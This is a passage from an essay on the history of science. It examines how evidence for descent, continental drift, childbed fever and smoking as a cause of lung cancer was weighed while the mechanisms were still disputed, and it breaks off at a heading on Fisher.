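Most naturalists accepted descent within about two decades. Gayon says it became common to speak of the "general fact of evolution", while the dispute over selection went on until the 1920s and 1930s. Huxley defended evolution in public but questioned selection, objecting that breeders had never produced two groups from one stock that were even slightly infertile with each other, as separate species often are. Darwin spent years asking botanists and animal breeders for a convincing case but never satisfied Huxley.

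Fleeming Jenkin, a Scottish engineer, made a more damaging objection in 1867. Like most people at the time, he assumed that children are a blend of their parents. Suppose an animal is born with legs 8 mm longer than usual and mates with an ordinary one. The young will have an extra 4 mm, and if they mate with ordinary animals too, the next generations will have 2 mm and then 1 mm. After n generations of such crosses the difference is

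8 / 2ⁿ mm,

which is less than a hundredth of a millimetre after ten. A rare variation would therefore vanish before a modest advantage could spread it. Darwin answered by relying more on small differences that many individuals share. This helped, but blending would still use up variation quickly unless something kept replacing it.

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, attacked the time that selection needed. In 1862 he calculated how long the Earth had taken to cool from a molten state. Temperature rises with depth in mines, and the rise becomes gentler as the Earth loses heat. If heat moves through the rock only by conduction, the age is

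t = T² / (πκG²),

where T is the original temperature above that of the surface, G is the present rise in temperature per metre of depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Thomson took T as about 3,900 °C and G as 1 °C for every 27 metres, which gave an age of nearly 100 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million at first, but later favoured the lower end. Darwin believed that selection worked very slowly, and called Thomson's views on the age of the Earth one of his "sorest troubles".

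Both objections were reasonable, though they rested on mistakes that few people could have spotted then. Heat moves through the Earth's interior by slow churning as well as by conduction, and radioactive elements release more of it. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Both were objections to selection as Darwin described it, and neither showed that species had separate origins. A naturalist who found them convincing could still accept descent and look for another cause, preferably a faster one.

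Naturalists who accepted descent disagreed about what caused it. Some preferred the inheritance of acquired characters, which Darwin also accepted as a lesser cause. Others thought that an internal tendency drove lineages in a fixed direction, or that God guided the variations. Supporters of saltation, evolution by sudden jumps, included Huxley, Darwin's cousin Francis Galton and many of the first geneticists.

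Genetics eventually answered Jenkin's objection. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which biologists rediscovered in 1900, showed that parents pass on discrete factors, now called genes. A child either receives a given copy or does not, so the gene is not diluted. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out how selection would affect such genes. In the simplest case, if carriers of a gene leave 1% more offspring, the odds that an individual carries it are multiplied by 1.01 each generation. For the gene to spread from 1% of a population to 99%, the odds must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 920 generations. A small advantage was therefore enough to spread a gene through a population, and biologists could now test such predictions on real populations.

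This history shows that people can accept a change while disputing its cause, but the proposed cause may still have helped persuade them. The biologist David Baum and the philosopher Joel Velasco, who both replied to Sober, argue that selection made descent easier to believe because it gave readers at least one way that very different animals could have come from the same ancestor. Even readers who doubted that selection was the main cause could be somewhat more confident in descent as a result. Darwin published his evidence for descent and his proposed cause in the same book, so it is hard to know how much each changed people's minds.

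### Five proteins and 34 million trees

In 1982 David Penny, Les Foulds and Michael Hendy published a test of descent that did not rely on selection. They wanted to answer the philosopher Karl Popper, who had called Darwinism a "metaphysical research program" and not a testable theory. They reasoned that if a group of species share a history, their different proteins should all carry traces of it, so evolutionary trees built separately from each protein should look alike.

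They used five proteins from 11 species. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, and the same protein often differs at a few positions between species. For each protein, they looked for the family tree that needed the fewest changes. Suppose that at one position humans and chimpanzees have one amino acid, while cows and sheep have another. A tree that pairs humans with chimpanzees and cows with sheep needs one change to explain this, but a tree that pairs humans with cows and chimpanzees with sheep needs two.

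Three species can form only one tree, if we ignore which point on it is the oldest. It has three branches, and a fourth species can join any of them. There are then five branches for the fifth species to join, seven for the sixth, and so on up to 17 for the eleventh. The number of possible trees is

3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17 = 34,459,425.

Computers at the time could not check every possible tree, so the researchers devised a shortcut. If a partly built tree already needed more changes than the best complete tree found so far, they discarded every tree that could be built from it.

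The trees from the five proteins were similar, as descent predicts, whereas unrelated trees would almost never be similar. Every tree for 11 species has eight inner branches, each dividing the species into two groups. Two trees drawn at random share an average of only about 0.2 divisions, and more than three-quarters of such pairs share none.

There is no obvious reason why selection, without common ancestry, would produce the same grouping of the 11 species in all five proteins. Selection might make one protein similar in animals that live in similar ways, but the five proteins do different jobs. Haemoglobin carries oxygen, for example, while fibrinopeptides are fragments that come off when blood clots.

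The prediction can also fail, which makes it a test. Gayon describes how bacteria pass genes to one another as well as to their offspring. Trees built from different bacterial genes can therefore conflict, and some biologists now doubt that a single tree can represent the history of such organisms. The 1982 result supports a shared history for 11 species, but it doesn't show that all life forms one tree.

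It also didn't really answer Popper, who had mainly complained about natural selection and had already withdrawn that complaint in 1978. Agreement between protein trees is evidence about ancestry, and the trees would agree about as well if the changes in the proteins had spread by chance rather than by natural selection.

### Fact, theory and tailbones

American creationists used the same confusion more publicly around 1980. They argued that evolution was only a theory, and cited disputes among biologists as evidence that the theory was in trouble. Gould took part in some of these disputes. He thought that new species usually arose quickly by geological standards and then changed little, and he was furious that creationists quoted him as if he had denied evolution. In his 1981 essay he answered that evolution is both a fact and a theory. He wrote that facts are "the world's data" and theories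 explain them, and that humans evolved from apelike ancestors whether or not Darwin was right about the mechanism. By "fact" he meant something so well confirmed that it would be "perverse to withhold provisional assent". Moran's *Evolution is a Fact and a Theory* (1993) collects similar statements by other biologists, some older than Gould's.

The biologist Jerry Coyne objected on his blog, Why Evolution Is True (2015), that natural selection now meets Gould's standard too. Biologists have watched it work in nature, and no other credible explanation exists for features that look designed, such as the camouflage of a flatfish. Coyne still regards the claim that selection caused most evolutionary change as a hypothesis, because much of the change in DNA may be due to genetic drift, in which a gene becomes more or less common by chance.

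Coyne is right that "fact" is a poor label for descent if it implies that selection is not also a fact. But his criticism doesn't refute Gould's main point, because biologists can be very sure of both descent and selection and still need different evidence for each. Gould himself had said that facts and theories are not ranked by certainty, so a theory can be as secure as a fact.

The other, more fundamental criticism came from one of Coyne's readers, who pointed out that common descent is itself an explanation of what we observe. Biologists infer it from data such as fossils and protein sequences. Gayon likewise calls Darwin's tree a low-level theory about the general pattern of evolution. In a reviewer's comment on *How stands the Tree of Life a century and a half after The Origin?*, W. Ford Doolittle separates the pattern of groups within groups from descent as the natural cause of that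 pattern.

Descent can be either an explanation or the thing to be explained, depending on the question. It explains why a bat's wing and a human hand have the same arrangement of bones, since both species inherited that arrangement from a common ancestor. If the question is why the wing and the hand have become so different, descent is part of what needs explaining, and selection is the explanation. Padian (2013), in *Correcting some common misrepresentations of evolution in textbooks and the media*, credits Darwin with using the two ideas together in this way, descent for the shared body plan and selection for the adaptive differences.

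Sober shows that the two claims are also connected when biologists weigh the evidence. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, and sharks and dolphins both have a torpedo shape. The tailbones are much better evidence of common ancestry, because humans have no use for a tail. We can write the strength of either piece of evidence as

P(shared trait | common ancestor) / P(shared trait | separate ancestors).

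This ratio is high for the tailbone but near 1 for the torpedo shape, since selection would tend to give large, fast swimmers that shape whatever their ancestry. To judge the ratio, a biologist has to know what selection would probably do, but selection need not have done anything. Sober says that a world full of useless similarities would be ideal for detecting common ancestry.

Useful traits can also be evidence of common ancestry. Hodge objected that bats, monkeys and whales all have useful forelimbs, yet their shared bone structure is still good evidence of ancestry, because flying, grasping and swimming do not require the same bones. Sober agreed. Chris Haufe, another philosopher in the exchange, pointed out that the strength of the evidence also depends on the rival explanation. The anatomist Richard Owen had explained shared structures by an ideal plan, or archetype. A useless tailbone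 is strong evidence against separate adaptation, but less clearly evidence against a shared plan.

Once biologists have established common ancestry, they can use it to test claims about selection. One such claim is that sutures, the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull, evolved because they let the skull compress during birth. Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles have sutures too, although they only have to break out of an egg. If all three groups had separate origins, the birds and reptiles would be little evidence about mammals. But they share an ancestor, and the history that needs the fewest changes is that this ancestor already had sutures and laid eggs. Sutures therefore did not evolve for birth, although they are useful for it and may be indispensable.

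## Traces of the past: continental drift and the missing driving force

Biologists accepted descent quickly, even though they argued about its cause for decades, but geologists took about fifty years to accept that continents move at all. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, first proposed the idea in a lecture on 6 January 1912, as he recalled in the 1929 edition of *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*. It became a standard part of geology only in the late 1960s. The history only partly supports the usual textbook explanation for the delay, which is that geologists rejected the idea because they knew of no force that could move a continent.

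### The evidence for movement

Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since moved apart. The most familiar evidence is the match between the coasts of Africa and South America. Many people had noticed it before him, including Francis Bacon in 1620, according to the Geological Society. By itself the match was weak evidence. *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011) reproduces a map on which the Yale geologist Chester Longwell fitted Australia into the Arabian Sea between Africa and India, where nobody thought it had ever been.

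Wegener therefore also compared the rocks on the two coasts. A belt of folded mountains crosses the southern tip of Africa, and another of similar age and structure lies near Buenos Aires. Closing the Atlantic brings them roughly into line. Discover Magazine's *Continental Drift* quotes Wegener comparing this to matching the edges of a torn newspaper and then checking whether the lines of print run across the tear. In 1927 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a much longer comparison of the two continents, in which a hostile reviewer counted 51 similarities.

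Rocks on both sides of the South Atlantic also contain matching fossils, such as *Glossopteris*, an extinct seed plant, and *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile. Most geologists explained such matches by land bridges that had since sunk, and du Toit admitted that fossils could not settle the matter, because land animals could have crossed a bridge as easily as a joined continent. But gravity measurements had shown that continents float on denser rock, a balance called isostasy, so a large bridge of light rock should not have sunk to the ocean floor. According to Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016), the rise and fall of such bridges should also have shifted the sea over the land and back, but the rocks contain no record of this.

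Traces of ancient ice were harder to explain without moving the continents. A sunken land bridge could explain why the same plant grew in Africa and Brazil, but not why there were glaciers near the equator. Around 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South Africa, South America, Australia and India, some of which are now in or near the tropics. Scratches in the South African rock show that the ice there flowed south, away from the equator, and that some of it came from the north-east, where there is now only sea. In 1921 du Toit drew a map with the southern continents joined. On it, the scattered deposits fitted under one ice cap of reasonable size, with ice flowing more or less outwards from the middle. An arrow showing ice flow in India pointed the wrong way, but du Toit noted that he had little information from there.

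### Two forces that were far too weak

In *La Genèse des Continents et des Océans*, the French translation of his third edition, Wegener presented his evidence for continental drift in chapters III to VII and left the forces that might cause it until chapter XIII, the last. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in her chapter *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s*, calls his tone in those final fifteen pages decidedly more tentative than in the rest of the book.

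Wegener suggested two forces, both of which depend on the Earth's rotation. The first was the "pole-fleeing" force. The spinning Earth bulges at the equator, and because continents stand higher than the ocean floor, a slight force pulls them towards the equator. The second came from the tides. The Moon raises a small bulge in the solid Earth as well as in the sea, the Earth's rotation carries the bulge slightly ahead of the Moon, and the Moon pulls it back. Wegener thought this pull might drag the continents westwards.

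The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that neither the tidal force nor the pole-fleeing force was nearly strong enough to move the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes summarised the results in *Radioactivity and Earth movements* (1931). The tidal force would have to be ten thousand million times stronger to have the effects that Wegener and others attributed to it, and at that strength it would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. The pole-fleeing force reaches at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, roughly the pressure under 5 cm of water. Holmes called it "hopelessly inadequate". He also pointed out that this force should have spread the continents evenly about the equator when the Earth was young and its interior less stiff. Since they are not there now, some other force must have moved them against it.

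Geologists still agree with Jeffreys about these two forces. But according to the Linda Hall Library, he went further in 1924, when he gave drift a single paragraph in an appendix and called it "impossible". The weakness of two forces did not justify that word. To rule out drift altogether, a critic had to show that the rock beneath the continents would block them no matter what force pushed them. Geophysicists argued that it would, because earthquake waves travel through the Earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid, and such rock seemed too rigid for continents to move through.

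### New York, 1926

On the evening of 15 November 1926, American geologists met in New York to discuss Wegener's hypothesis. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, a Dutch geologist who worked for an American oil company, organised the meeting and was almost alone in supporting drift. The book that followed in 1928 also included papers by Wegener and other Europeans who probably did not attend.

Van der Gracht compared the dispute with one from his student days, when geologists denied that huge sheets of rock in the Alps could have slid over one another. Field evidence had since convinced them, but he said that how the sheets had moved was still almost as puzzling as before.

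His American colleagues raised many objections unrelated to forces. Charles Schuchert, a fossil expert at Yale, argued that if the continents had been joined, their marine fossils should share 50 to 75% of their species, but he found only 5%. Bailey Willis of Stanford held that the matching coasts counted against drift, because any force strong enough to tear a continent apart would have broken up its edges. Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago listed 18 objections and repeated a colleague's remark that anyone who believed Wegener would have to forget 70 years of geology and start again. Longwell did raise the problem of forces, writing that geophysicists knew of only tiny horizontal ones.

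Several contributors complained that Wegener, like an advocate, collected evidence for only one side. But in his own paper he pointed out evidence that could have refuted him. American geologists had reported glacial deposits near Boston and elsewhere from a time when his maps placed those areas in the tropics. If the reports were right, he wrote, they flatly contradicted his account of the ancient climate. According to Krill, later work showed that none of the deposits had been left by ice at that time.

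### Holmes looks inside the Earth

In 1927 Holmes offered the *American Journal of Science* a paper on a much stronger source of movement, currents of slowly flowing rock. Schuchert, one of its editors, rejected it. Holmes presented the idea in a lecture in January 1928 and published it in full in Glasgow three years later.

Holmes began with the heat that continents lose, about 60 calories a year from each square centimetre. The radioactive elements in just 14 km of granite would replace all of it, so any radioactivity further down must produce extra heat. Holmes assumed that the rock beneath the crust, now called the mantle, produces only 1/700 as much heat as a common type of basalt. Even so, the total would be about 24 times what all the world's volcanoes were thought to release. Something else had to carry the heat away, and he suggested convection, in which hot material rises, cools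 and sinks again.

Convection is possible only if the mantle can flow. Holmes estimated its viscosity, or resistance to flow, from the land that had been rising since the last great ice sheets melted. He used the formula

V = gH³T / 3L²,

where V is the viscosity, g the acceleration due to gravity, H the thickness of the layer that flows, T the time since the ice began to retreat and L the width of the rising area. He took T as 20,000 years and L as 1,000 km. H might be anything from 30 to 3,000 km, which put V between about 5 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10²³ in the units of the time. Convection would stop only at about 10²⁶, so even his highest estimate was some 200 times too low to prevent it. The earthquake waves did not contradict this, because a material can be rigid for the few seconds in which a wave passes and still flow over thousands of years.

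Holmes proposed that a current rising under a continent would divide and drag the two halves of the continent apart, leaving new ocean floor between them. Ahead of the moving continents, old ocean floor would turn into a denser rock and sink. He estimated a speed of about 5 cm a year, which would open an Atlantic 5,000 km wide in 100 million years.

Holmes took the traces of ancient ice, not convection, as "definite geological proof" that continents had moved. He offered convection as the explanation and treated the movement as a severe test of it. He thought currents could have carried Africa north from the South Pole, though he admitted that his treatment was "almost entirely qualitative".

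### Did geologists reject drift because it had no mechanism?

The standard textbook explanation for the rejection of continental drift is that it lacked a credible mechanism, according to *The shifting fortunes of drift* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of Oreskes's work. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) argued that this explanation is wrong, and that drift was unacceptable because it seemed to conflict with the way American geologists worked.

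Part of Oreskes's case is that several mechanisms were available, and her shorter account, *Continental Drift*, describes three. Reginald Daly of Harvard thought that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer beneath the continents, so that even small forces could move them. The third mechanism was Holmes's convection, and Oreskes says that many geologists believed he had found the cause.

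Geologists had accepted other changes without an agreed cause, such as the sliding sheets in the Alps. Another example is the American theory that thick piles of sediment in sinking troughs had turned into mountain ranges. Oreskes describes this theory as vague about how that happened.

She gives three reasons for the American hostility. Americans believed that a good geologist collects observations and weighs several hypotheses against them, whereas Wegener seemed to have started with one grand theory and looked for support. They also used a version of isostasy which assumed that differences in the crust's density, not its thickness, held mountains up. This method had predicted gravity very accurately across the United States, but drift appeared to contradict it, because drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places. Finally, they relied on uniformitarianism, the principle that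 geologists should interpret the past by what they see today. A geologist who found fossils of tropical animals would infer a tropical climate. If moving continents could rearrange climates and leave land in the tropics without tropical animals, such inferences no longer looked safe.

In 1933 Schuchert and Willis proposed that narrow strips of land like Panama had once linked the continents. American geologists widely accepted these links, although the only evidence for most of them was the fossils they were meant to explain. This suggests the geologists did not apply the same standard of proof to every hypothesis.

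However, the missing force mattered to people at the time. Daly wrote in 1926 that geologists were "going slow" on drift because nobody had found the force or measured the resistance to it. Van der Gracht, who wanted drift to succeed, called the lack of a sufficient mechanism the most serious objection. Krill, a geologist very critical of the Americans, describes a vicious circle in which few geophysicists looked for a better force because geologists told them Wegener's evidence was worthless, and those geologists dismissed the evidence because they knew of no force. There were also reasons to doubt some of the proposed mechanisms. Holmes thought Joly's faced serious physical difficulties, and in 1974 critics of plate tectonics still cited an argument by Jeffreys against convection. Accounts also differ on how many people knew of Holmes's idea. Oreskes says his papers were widely read, but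 Krill says most North American geologists never saw the full version.

The best evidence for Oreskes's argument is that European geologists were more receptive to drift than American ones, although they had the same calculations from Jeffreys and also lacked an agreed force. The missing mechanism can explain why geologists on both continents hesitated, but not why Americans were so much more hostile.

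### Directions frozen into rock

New measurements reopened the question in the 1950s. When lava cools, its iron-bearing minerals become magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles, and at a latitude λ it dips below the horizontal by an angle I, where

tan I = 2 tan λ.

A lava whose magnetism dips by 49° therefore formed at a latitude of about 30°. If that lava now lies at 50° in the same hemisphere, either the land has moved about 2,200 km further from the equator or the pole has moved. (A single lava flow could mislead, because the magnetic pole wanders a little, so geophysicists average many flows.)

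It takes rocks from two continents to tell whether the land or the pole moved. If only the pole had moved, rocks from both continents should give the same path for it. British groups led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn made many of these measurements, and by the late 1950s the results from India and Australia favoured moving continents. Researchers could see that the paths disagreed without knowing what had moved India.

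Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea in a new form. He proposed that hot rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges, long chains of underwater mountains, and that the sea floor spreads away from them on both sides. Geophysicists were also finding that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. During the reversed periods, a compass needle would have pointed south.

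In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews combined the two ideas, as the Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley did independently. New rock at a ridge would record the direction of the magnetic field as it cooled, then move away to either side. The sea floor should therefore have parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, in the same order on each side of the ridge. Ships could detect the stripes by towing a magnetometer, since normal stripes slightly strengthen the field above them and reversed stripes weaken it. The United States Navy had paid for large surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, so much of the data already existed. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a magnetic record from the South Pacific whose two halves were almost mirror images.

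The stripes also give a speed. The last full reversal of the field took place about 780,000 years ago, a date that comes from the radioactive decay of potassium in lava on land. Suppose that the first boundary between normal and reversed rock lies 35 km from a ridge on each side. Then

speed = 35 km / 0.78 million years ≈ 45 km per million years = 4.5 cm a year.

Each side moves away from the ridge at that speed, so the two sides separate at about 9 cm a year.

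One boundary proves little, since some speed will fit any distance, but older stripes provide a test. The field was also normal for a short time between about 1.07 and 0.99 million years ago, so if the speed has stayed the same, there should be a narrow normal stripe between about 44 and 48 km from the ridge. If the sea floor had not spread, it would be very unlikely that a long series of stripes on both sides of a ridge matched such predictions.

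The stripes could not show what was moving the sea floor. In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, worked out the geometry of how rigid plates of crust and upper mantle would move across a sphere, which required no account of the forces. The idea of convection had still been useful, because it led Hess to sea-floor spreading, which led to a prediction that could have failed. But most geologists accepted the movement while its driving force was still in dispute.

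### Centimetres a year

Wegener had hoped to measure a continent's movement directly. *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper report from 1934, describes how explorers had measured the longitude of Sabine Island, off eastern Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. From their results, Wegener inferred that Greenland was drifting west at about 30 metres a year. Greenland is actually moving away from Europe at about 2 cm a year, so his figure was about 1,500 times too high.

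The apparent drift was an artefact. The explorers had found their longitude by comparing local time with Greenwich time, which they worked out from the position of the Moon. So far north, an error of one second in the comparison shifts the result by about 125 metres, so an error of nine seconds could account for all of the supposed movement between 1870 and 1906. Wegener was right that the continents had moved, but this measurement did not support his claim.

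Satellites can now measure the movement directly. A receiver fixed to solid rock calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Any one reading may be out by more than the ground moves in a year, but thousands of readings over several years reveal a steady trend. Oreskes gives the average speed of the plates as 3 to 10 cm a year. Australia, one of the faster ones, moves about 7 cm a year. By 2020 it was 1.8 metres from its 1994 position, so the government updated the coordinates on its maps. For most plates, the satellite speeds agree closely with those calculated from the magnetic stripes, even though the stripe speeds are averages over millions of years and depend on different assumptions.

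Geologists now generally accept that the plates are part of a system of convection, as Holmes suggested, but they think the plates themselves drive much of the motion. Ocean floor cools and becomes denser as it moves away from a ridge. Eventually it sinks into the mantle at a deep trench and pulls the rest of the plate after it, a process geologists call slab pull. (Holmes also included sinking ocean floor in his theory, though he thought it mainly helped the currents along.) Slab pull explains why the Pacific plate, which has long sinking edges, moves much faster than the North American plate, which has hardly any.

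Other forces act on the plates, and geophysicists still disagree about how large they are. Plates tend to slide away from the raised ridges, and the mantle beneath them may drag them forwards in some places and hold them back in others. India's speed before it ran into Asia is hard to explain. It moved north at more than 15 cm a year, faster than any large plate moves today. Some researchers think a plume of hot rock rising from deep in the mantle gave it an extra push, and others think two sinking slabs were pulling it at once.

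## Comparisons between patients: childbed fever, and smoking and lung cancer

Geologists could not rerun the Earth's history without convection to see whether the continents would have stayed put, but doctors can often compare people exposed to a suspected cause with similar people who were not. Sometimes they can also remove the cause and watch what happens. Using these methods, Ignaz Semmelweis found in 1847 that doctors were carrying childbed fever to their patients on their hands, and British and American researchers found in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. It took about thirty more years to describe the mechanism properly for childbed fever, and about forty for lung cancer.

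### Two clinics in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that women can catch during or just after childbirth, and it kills when it spreads through the body. The General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, which treated women for free and used them to train students. From October 1840, all the medical students went to the first clinic and all the student midwives to the second. The clinics admitted women on alternate days, except that the first had one extra day at the weekend, so the two groups of women should have been very similar.

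Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who became an assistant in the first clinic in 1846, published the clinics' records in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever* (1861). The table also includes figures from Mádai's *Semmelweis és a statisztikai tudomány* (1970) for the 1830s, when both clinics trained both kinds of student.

| Period | Deaths, first clinic | Deaths, second clinic |
|---|---|---|
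| 1833–1840 | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| 1841–1846 | 9.9% (1,989 of 20,042) | 3.9% (691 of 17,791) |
| 1846 alone | 11.4% (459 of 4,010) | 2.8% (105 of 3,754) |
| 1848 | 1.3% (45 of 3,556) | 1.3% (43 of 3,219) |

The gap in the 1840s was too large and too steady to be luck, and the records made it look smaller than it was. When deaths were frequent, the first clinic sent its sick women to other wards, and those wards recorded the deaths. The second clinic rarely did this. Semmelweis estimated that the first clinic transferred 60 to 80 of its 255 patients in May 1841.

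A confounder could have made the difference in deaths between the two clinics look larger. According to Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, women in Vienna knew the first clinic's reputation and tried to arrive on the other clinic's days. The healthier ones probably managed this more often, and nobody recorded how healthy the women were on arrival.

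Semmelweis ruled out several causes by comparing the clinics. Many doctors blamed influences in the air or the ground, but these should have harmed women in both clinics. Others blamed fright, because a priest walked through the first clinic ringing a bell on his way to the dying. Semmelweis had him take another route in silence, but the women kept dying. He even had women in the first clinic give birth on their sides, simply because those in the second clinic did.

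### Particles from the dead

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as the bodies of women with childbed fever and of their newborn babies, and Semmelweis concluded that they had all died of the same disease. He already knew that Kolletschka had died because material from a corpse had entered his blood. Student midwives did not attend autopsies, but medical students and their teachers went from dissecting corpses to examining women in labour, and their hands still smelled of the corpses after they had washed with soap.

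Semmelweis called the material cadaverous particles, and reasoned that if he destroyed them, fewer women would die. In mid-May 1847 he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients. Over the last seven months of the year, 56 of 1,841 women died, or 3.0%, and in 1848 the rate was 1.3%. He claimed that the first clinic's death rate had already fallen below the second's in 1847, but he was wrong by his own figures, since the second clinic lost only 32 of 3,306 women that year, or 1.0%.

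Semmelweis also had to change his explanation. In October 1847 the staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, washed their hands with soap alone, and went on to the other patients. Eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. He concluded that decaying matter from a living body could cause the fever too, and told staff to wash with chlorine after such examinations.

An earlier fall in the first clinic's death rate, when nobody was washing in chlorine, was awkward for Semmelweis. Stang and colleagues recalculated the rate as 11.3% from July 1840 to October 1846 and 4.9% from November 1846 to March 1847. Semmelweis pointed out that another assistant, Breit, had held his post in those last five months, and that Breit and his students rarely took part in autopsies. When Semmelweis, who dissected a great deal, returned to the post, the rate rose to 18.3% in April. He wrote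 that only God knew how many women he had sent to an early grave. His explanation fits, but he found it after the event, and a sceptic could fairly reply that a rate which had halved once without chlorine might do so again.

It is also harder to say how many lives the washing saved than to show that it saved some, because we cannot tell from the records how far the first clinic's death rate would have fallen without it. Between 1846 and 1848 that rate fell by 10.2 percentage points. The second clinic's fell by 1.5 points, although its staff had not begun washing in chlorine. If the first clinic's rate would also have fallen by 1.5 points without washing, then washing accounts for the other 8.7 points, or about 310 deaths prevented in 1848. But the 1.5-point fall roughly halved the second clinic's rate. If the first clinic's rate would also have halved, to about 5.5%, washing prevented only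 about 150 deaths that year.

### Why did his colleagues resist?

Most senior obstetricians in Europe rejected Semmelweis's theory, and the usual explanation is that he had no acceptable mechanism. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, calls this the main reason his opponents gave. Many doctors believed that disease spread through miasma, or bad air, and particles on the hands had no place in that theory. Louis Pasteur did not grow the responsible bacterium, a streptococcus, from a patient's blood until about thirty years later.

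Stang and colleagues cite the lack of a germ theory, but also give other reasons. Few doctors were used to arguing from statistics. Semmelweis did not publish his own full account until 1861, the book was long-winded and repetitive, and he insulted people who disagreed with him.

*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) puts more weight on bad timing and on the authority of senior professors. Ferdinand von Hebra, a colleague who supported Semmelweis, announced the results at the end of 1847, when they still included the deaths that followed the cancer patient's examination. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, replied that the traces of matter under a doctor's nails were too small to kill anyone and that the improvement was a statistical fluctuation. Johann Klein, the head of the first clinic, also attributed the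 improvement to natural variation. He compared the 3.0% with a rate of 5.6% for the first five months of the year. Lynøe and colleagues think the 5.6% was wrong, because a table gives 912 births in February where 312 would fit the other months. With 312 births, the rate for those five months would be 7.8%.

Levy's two objections need different answers. He doubted the mechanism because the quantity of matter was so small, and Semmelweis could have replied that Kolletschka had died of a pinprick. Levy's other objection, that death rates fluctuated anyway, was reasonable early in 1848. Childbed fever came in waves, and the clinic's monthly death rate in 1841 had ranged from under 1% to over 22%, so the 1,841 births in the seven better months were weaker evidence of a change than the same number of independent births would have been. By February 1849 the clinic had averaged a 2.0% death rate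 over 21 months, and natural variation was no longer a good explanation.

The historians' accounts are compatible up to a point, since different doctors may have had different reasons. But Lynøe and colleagues also report that many doctors who rejected the theory adopted the chlorine wash, which suggests the theory was the main obstacle. Lynøe and colleagues think the results would have been better received if Semmelweis had presented the washing as a procedure that worked for unknown reasons. A colleague, Josef Skoda, proposed a commission to compare deaths with the staff's work in the autopsy room, but Klein protested and the ministry stopped it.

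After Semmelweis left, the death rate in the first clinic rose again and reached 9.1% in 1854, although officially the staff were still washing in chlorine. Semmelweis suspected that his successor, Carl Braun, who rejected his theory, had let the students neglect the washing.

### Were more people really dying of lung cancer?

In England and Wales, doctors recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947, about fifteen times as many. The population had grown and aged, but not nearly enough to explain the increase. Doctors in 1947 also had better X-rays and could look into the airways with a tube, so they recognised cancers that earlier doctors might have recorded as tuberculosis or pneumonia.

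Better diagnosis probably accounted for some of the rise. But recorded deaths rose much faster among men than among women, and doctors used the same X-ray machines for both. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), by the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues, describes a more direct check from a Copenhagen clinic to which local doctors sent patients with suspected tuberculosis. The clinic's methods of diagnosis hardly changed between 1941 and 1950, yet lung cancer among its male patients rose about as fast as in the national records. So a large part of the increase was real. None of this showed what had caused it, because cars, tarred roads and factory smoke had spread over the same years as cigarettes.

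### Asking patients, then waiting for doctors to die

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, two British medical statisticians, published their first comparison in 1950 as *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*. Their interviewers questioned 709 patients with lung cancer in London hospitals and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and similar age who was in hospital with another disease. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group.

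Doll and Hill had decided how many patients of each kind to interview, so the numbers cannot give the risk of lung cancer directly. They can give the odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the risks when a disease is rare:

(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) ≈ 14.

This figure is very uncertain because it depends on just two men. The amounts people smoked were more informative. Of the male smokers with lung cancer, 26% smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of male smokers in the comparison group.

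The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But some of these patients turned out not to have lung cancer, and their smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group. If the interviewers had created the difference between the lung cancer patients and the comparison group, the misdiagnosed patients should have looked like heavy smokers too.

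In 1951 Doll and Hill began a second study that avoided the problem altogether. They wrote to all the doctors in Britain asking how much they smoked, received about 40,000 usable replies, and waited. Because the doctors had answered before they fell ill, the illness could not affect what they reported. By 1956 the yearly death rates from lung cancer among men aged 35 and over were:

| Tobacco a day (1 gram is about one cigarette) | Deaths per 1,000 men |
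|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| 1–14 grams | 0.47 |
| 15–24 grams | 0.86 |
| 25 grams or more | 1.66 |

The heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers. The study continued for fifty years, and by the end the researchers could also include men who had given up smoking in the comparison. Doll and colleagues reported in 2004 that lung cancer killed 249 of every 100,000 smokers a year, 68 of every 100,000 former smokers, and 17 of every 100,000 men who had never smoked.

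### Fisher's inherited cause

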